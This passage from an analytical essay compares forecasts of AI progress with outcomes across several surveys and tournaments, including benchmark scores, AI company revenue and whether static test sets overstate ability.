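Alexander proposes that researchers mostly gave a number of years that matched how hard a task sounded. Tasks of medium difficulty sounded five to ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. The typical forecast date moved back by three years between the two surveys. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because many of the tasks they placed a few years ahead did arrive around then. The habit would produce errors on every kind of test.

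*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median date for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could do several things that no static test set measures well, including building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work.

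### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament offers some apparent support for the easy-benchmark explanation. Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and Metaculus offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. The forecasts had no overall bias, but they were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

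The other questions in this tournament didn't measure AI's abilities, so benchmark scores could rise surprisingly fast while other measures lagged even if the scores were accurate. We would expect the same pattern if the scores overstated AI's abilities. Some of the other questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others counted new papers over about six months, a number that depends partly on conference deadlines. Forecasters can overestimate the number of papers without being wrong about what AI can do. A real improvement in ability could also take years to affect the economy.

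The forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey in which the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Task | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
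| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast missed by 20 points. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

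In explaining their Cybench predictions, some forecasters said the benchmark was hard, and they didn't extend the trend in its scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that did well on Cybench might look dangerous. Forecasters could make either mistake with a sound test, so these reasons aren't evidence that Cybench was flawed.

Forecasters had a better reason to worry about shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from public software projects. Some predicted a high score because companwere working specifically to improve it. They overestimated the effect of this work, and the forecast was too high. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate how much companies will optimize for a test.

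Epoch AI found the revenue result most striking. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold that year, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Revenue doesn't measure ability directly, but it is hard to blame this error on leaked test answers. The result also differs from the Metaculus pattern, in which scores rose faster than expected but economic measures didn't.

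These forecasters didn't underestimate progress on benchmarks as badly as earlier groups had. Unusually, half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That expectation might explain their smaller errors, although the forecasters who expected it to happen later did slightly better.

### Few outcomes, many of them related

The easy-benchmark explanation would gain support if forecasters had consistently underestimated progress by a lot on static test sets and by little or nothing elsewhere. The 2022 tournament doesn't show this pattern, because the same people made a larger error on the olympiad than on the test sets. The 2016 survey shows it only if we compare some language tasks with games and leave out the Putnam. The Metaculus tournament comes closest, but its questions without benchmarks weren't about AI ability.

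None of these comparisons is strong enough to rule out the explanation. The 2022 tournament had only one relevant milestone without a static test set. The outcomes are also related, because advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and then led to the olympiad gold. Four results with one main cause are much weaker evidence than four independent ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found a similar problem in a sample of evidence on AI progress, where 52 of 71 quantitative results came from a single measurement programme.

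The milestones aren't a random sample of what AI might do. The Putnam, StarCraft and the World Series of Poker were already famous when Grace and her colleagues listed them. Fame can make a milestone arrive sooner, because companies want the publicity. If so, forecasters would underestimate AI's progress more on famous contests than on obscure tasks of the same difficulty, regardless of the kind of test.

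Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six months to two years away. Such a tournament could test the easy-benchmark explanation by pairing each static test set with new questions of the same kind and difficulty and asking the same people to forecast AI scores on both. If the explanation is right, their forecasts should be too low for the old questions and about right for the new ones.
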